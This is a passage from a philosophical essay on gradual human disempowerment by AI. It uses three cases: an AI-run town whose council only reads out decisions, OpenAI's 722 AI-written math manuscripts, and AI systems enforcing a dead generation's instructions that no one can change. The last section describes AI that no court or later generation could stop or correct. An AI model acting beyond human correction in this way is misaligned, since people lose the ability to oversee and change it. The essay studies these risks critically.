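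The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would lose their influence so quietly. He objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers and consider only feedback that makes matters worse. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to develop differently because their institutions differ. He is probably right that many people would resist, but he concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and workers gain little by striking if nobody needs their labour. His objection also concerns only how likely the outcome is and doesn't address how bad it would be.

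Suppose it happens, and that people survive and live well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss to humanity, but that loss might fall on individuals, on the community itself, or on nobody in particular. The answers in the three cases below are inferences from the philosophers' accounts of interests, most of which are not about AI.

### A council that only reads aloud

In two hundred years, AI systems might maintain the wall-building town's wall, teach its children, judge its lawsuits and plan its streets. The townspeople would still hold their midsummer festival. Their councillors would still put on robes, but only to read out decisions they couldn't change. Average well-being would have risen from 8 to 9.

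If the town's interest is the sum of its members' well-being, the town has gained. This is true even if running one's own affairs is part of living well, because the figure of 9 already includes that.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a future with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but the cultures remain marginal within modern states. They say that such an outcome isn't obviously bad in itself, though it would leave people much less able to steer how their culture develops. The comparison shows that a culture can flourish without much power. Its members still argue about it and change it, so it is more than a display. The town's council meeting is only a display, because nothing depends on what anyone says there, and MacIntyre would say that the argument that kept the tradition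 alive has stopped.

The most convincing loss is self-government, which people can have only together. Lovett and Riedener describe an interest in willing group action. The townspeople can still satisfy it by holding the festival, but not by running the town, which AI now manages. Each generation under this arrangement bears the loss, even if its members never had self-government and don't miss it.

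Ordinary people could lose something in a future managed by AI even if each of them had little control before. Chin and colleagues mention the argument that ordinary people never had control in the first place, and in a town with 10,000 voters, a single vote hardly ever decides anything. Similarly, one singer in a choir of a hundred makes little difference to the sound, but she would still lose something if a recording replaced the choir.

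A future managed by AI could fulfil some hopes of the dead and frustrate others. The mason's wall would still keep the sea out, as intended, but a councillor who spent her life on the charter so that her great-grandchildren could govern themselves would not get what she wanted. Whether this is bad for her depends, as before, on whether events after people's deaths can affect their welfare.

It is harder to say how the town itself is doing. The organisation that runs it may be achieving all its aims. But if AI systems also bring up the children, Patten's test suggests that the old community has ended, rather than become badly off, because its members no longer control how the next generation grows up. On that view, something else now uses the community's name and robes. Impersonal value gives less reason to see a loss, unless a self-governing town is good in a way that isn't good for anybody.

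People who welcome such a future could point out that AI may save practices that would otherwise disappear. If a language has a dozen elderly speakers, an AI system might record them and then speak the language with children for as long as they like. Children who learned it this way could joke and quarrel in it with each other. People who didn't have to work for a living could give more time to the festival, and they would take part because they wanted to. They would also find it easier to say no, a freedom Habermas thought essential.

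This is a good reply about the language and the festival, but not about the council. People can choose to speak a dialect, but governing also requires that their decisions have an effect. The loss would be much smaller if they could take back the schools and courts whenever they wanted, even if they never did.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, the American company OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 groups of related results, including claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. On average, a result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI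 Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed answer to a question in operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

Mathematicians have so far checked only part of this work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more. A company representative said that about half the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

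About 42 per cent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group has one main result, that is about 156 out of 372. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

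Even a proof in Lean leaves people with something to check. It doesn't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. The Lean code may also differ from the written proof. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, together with Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper.

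Even if the proofs are correct, whether humanity has won Knutzen's relay race depends partly on what the team was trying to do. If mathematicians only wanted to know which statements are true, any correct proof would achieve that, however it came about. But Knutzen describes the goal of science as comprehension, and some of the manuscripts are very hard to comprehend. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Outsiders can't yet try to understand a later result, about the theory that underlies much of particle physics, because five physicists want to be convinced by OpenAI's 1,147-page proof before anyone else sees it. If nobody understands a proof, the team hasn't yet won in Knutzen's sense, even if a computer has checked every line.

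Suppose that people do come to understand these proofs as well as they would a colleague's. If they also chose the question and built the AI system, it seems fair to say that they made the discovery with a new instrument, as astronomers do with a telescope. This would be different from a relay team using a vehicle, which would defeat the purpose of the race because the point is to run it. Earlier mathematicians whose methods the proof uses would then share in the achievement as much as if a person had written it.

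It is less clear that people have won if the AI system also chose the question. Several mathematicians suspect that this happened with some of the manuscripts, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked. The prompts might settle the matter, but OpenAI didn't publish them with the manuscripts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts. People also disagree about whose work went into the results. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier-Stokes problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

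Even if AI achieves what people were working toward, some of them may lose something. Quanta Magazine describes the mathematician van Doorn, who thought that AI might soon be better at mathematics than he was. He wanted to finish his projects while he still could, because "I want them to be mine". An AI solution satisfies someone who wants a problem solved, but not someone who wants to solve it personally or wants human beings to solve it. Most cancer researchers would surely be delighted if AI found a cure tomorrow. The mason might have wanted only a finished wall, or she might have wanted her own town to finish it.

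People's total well-being would be higher if AI did the work. If machines had completed the sea wall just after the second generation, without loss to anyone, the first two generations would have lost 2 between them and later ones would have gained at least 10. The total would be at least 8, instead of 6, and the mason might have lived to see the result. The town itself would also gain if it does well whenever its aims are fulfilled, but not if it has to fulfil them itself.

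The impersonal value of discoveries depends on whether anybody understands them, and perhaps on how many people take part in making them. Masny claims that a faster history can be just as meaningful, assuming equal participation. The claim therefore doesn't cover a future in which AI completes science while hardly anyone takes part. Later generations would also lose a shared activity. Mathematicians, for example, find new techniques and questions by working through hard problems, often together.

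OpenAI presents its models as tools that help people continue their work. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős had already inspired further work. The company has an interest in saying this, but some mathematicians are also hopeful. Willison (2026) quotes a description of what Terence Tao calls "big mathematics", in which people take the creative parts of a large problem and AI does most of the technical work.

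Whether people benefit in this way may depend on how they divide the work with AI. Chin and colleagues describe a study of management consultants who used AI. Those who worked through problems jointly with it, or gave it only selected tasks, gained new skills, while those who handed over both the analysis and the judgement finished quickly but gained none. Mathematics differs from consultancy, but a generation of mathematicians who only asked AI for answers might well lose the ability to follow them.

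People could also choose to continue a project after AI had overtaken them, as they still play chess although computers play it better. Nobody would have to toil for a building that only later generations could live in, which would answer Kant's worry about fairness. But the project would change from getting further than anyone or anything had before to keeping an activity going. This might matter little to a painter, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to find out what nobody knew.

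### Instructions that never lapse

Paine observed that old laws stay in force only as long as the living leave them unrepealed. The living also have to enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, even in a dictatorship. AI systems could carry out the instructions of a dead generation without needing anyone's consent.

Jedlička comes closest to this case in his discussion of "foundational imprints", early decisions about how to train and govern AI systems that leave lasting traces in later ones. He compares them to Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, a political decision that settled a dispute between railways with different track widths. But an imprint can be lasting without being permanent, and he expects countries to follow different paths. Chin and colleagues count being unable to change one's goals as a way of losing control, and they say that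 one group can have control when another has lost it. So if one generation's instructions bind all later ones, that generation has control that its successors lack.

This generation's concerns for the future would therefore be safer than any earlier generation's, but its successors could do little about their own. Janna Thompson's test rules out such instructions, because few people would accept them from their predecessors. An instruction to finish a wall is a slightly harder case, because machines would spare successors the labour, but it would still determine what happened to their coast. And if every generation could reserve some of the machines forever, later generations would eventually have none left.

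It is also hard to keep assuming that everyone lives well. Thomas Betton's trust shows how outdated instructions can become. Machines that followed his terms exactly, and that no court could stop, would still be looking for British slaves to ransom. Suppose that each generation faces a 5 per cent chance of some change that makes its instructions seriously harmful. If people can correct the instructions before the next generation, about one generation in twenty suffers. If nobody can ever correct them, each harm continues, and on average about 7.8 of the first twenty generations suffer. The sum of people's well-being would then probably be lower, with the loss falling on those who live after the change, unless they live just as well anyway.

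Later people might even approve of the instructions, because the same AI systems could raise them to. Their approval would prove little, as would the contentment of a child in Quebec, who might be happy with whichever language she grew up speaking. Habermas's objection applies much better to this case than to Quebec's school law, which later voters can repeal. The townspeople also can't decide together what to do, because somebody else has already decided, and every later generation loses that shared good even if it doesn't notice.

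If the town has a welfare of its own, how well it is doing depends on what that welfare consists of. If a group does well whenever its aims are fulfilled, the town would be doing superbly, since nobody could change its aims and machines would always fulfil them. Patterson thinks a group's good involves acting autonomously, and by that standard the town would be doing terribly. This second result is more believable, but perhaps only because we are thinking of the people who live there. There may also be an impersonal loss if the instructions rule out discoveries or ways of life that would have been valuable in themselves.

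A defender of binding instructions could say that constitutions also bind later people, often for their own good. A generation might tell AI systems never to let anyone abolish elections, burn the archives or poison the river, and these rules would protect later generations' ability to set their own goals. Chin and colleagues think humanity may benefit from changing its goals slowly, because people then have time to find out whether the new goals are good for them. A town might also be more willing to start a sea wall if it had a reliable promise that machines would finish it.

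But somebody has to decide what counts as an election, and in three hundred years the founders' definition might exclude a better way of governing. The town could instead let later residents change any instruction by a two-thirds vote in two successive generations. That would prevent one reckless generation from burning the archives and still let people correct the founders' mistakes.
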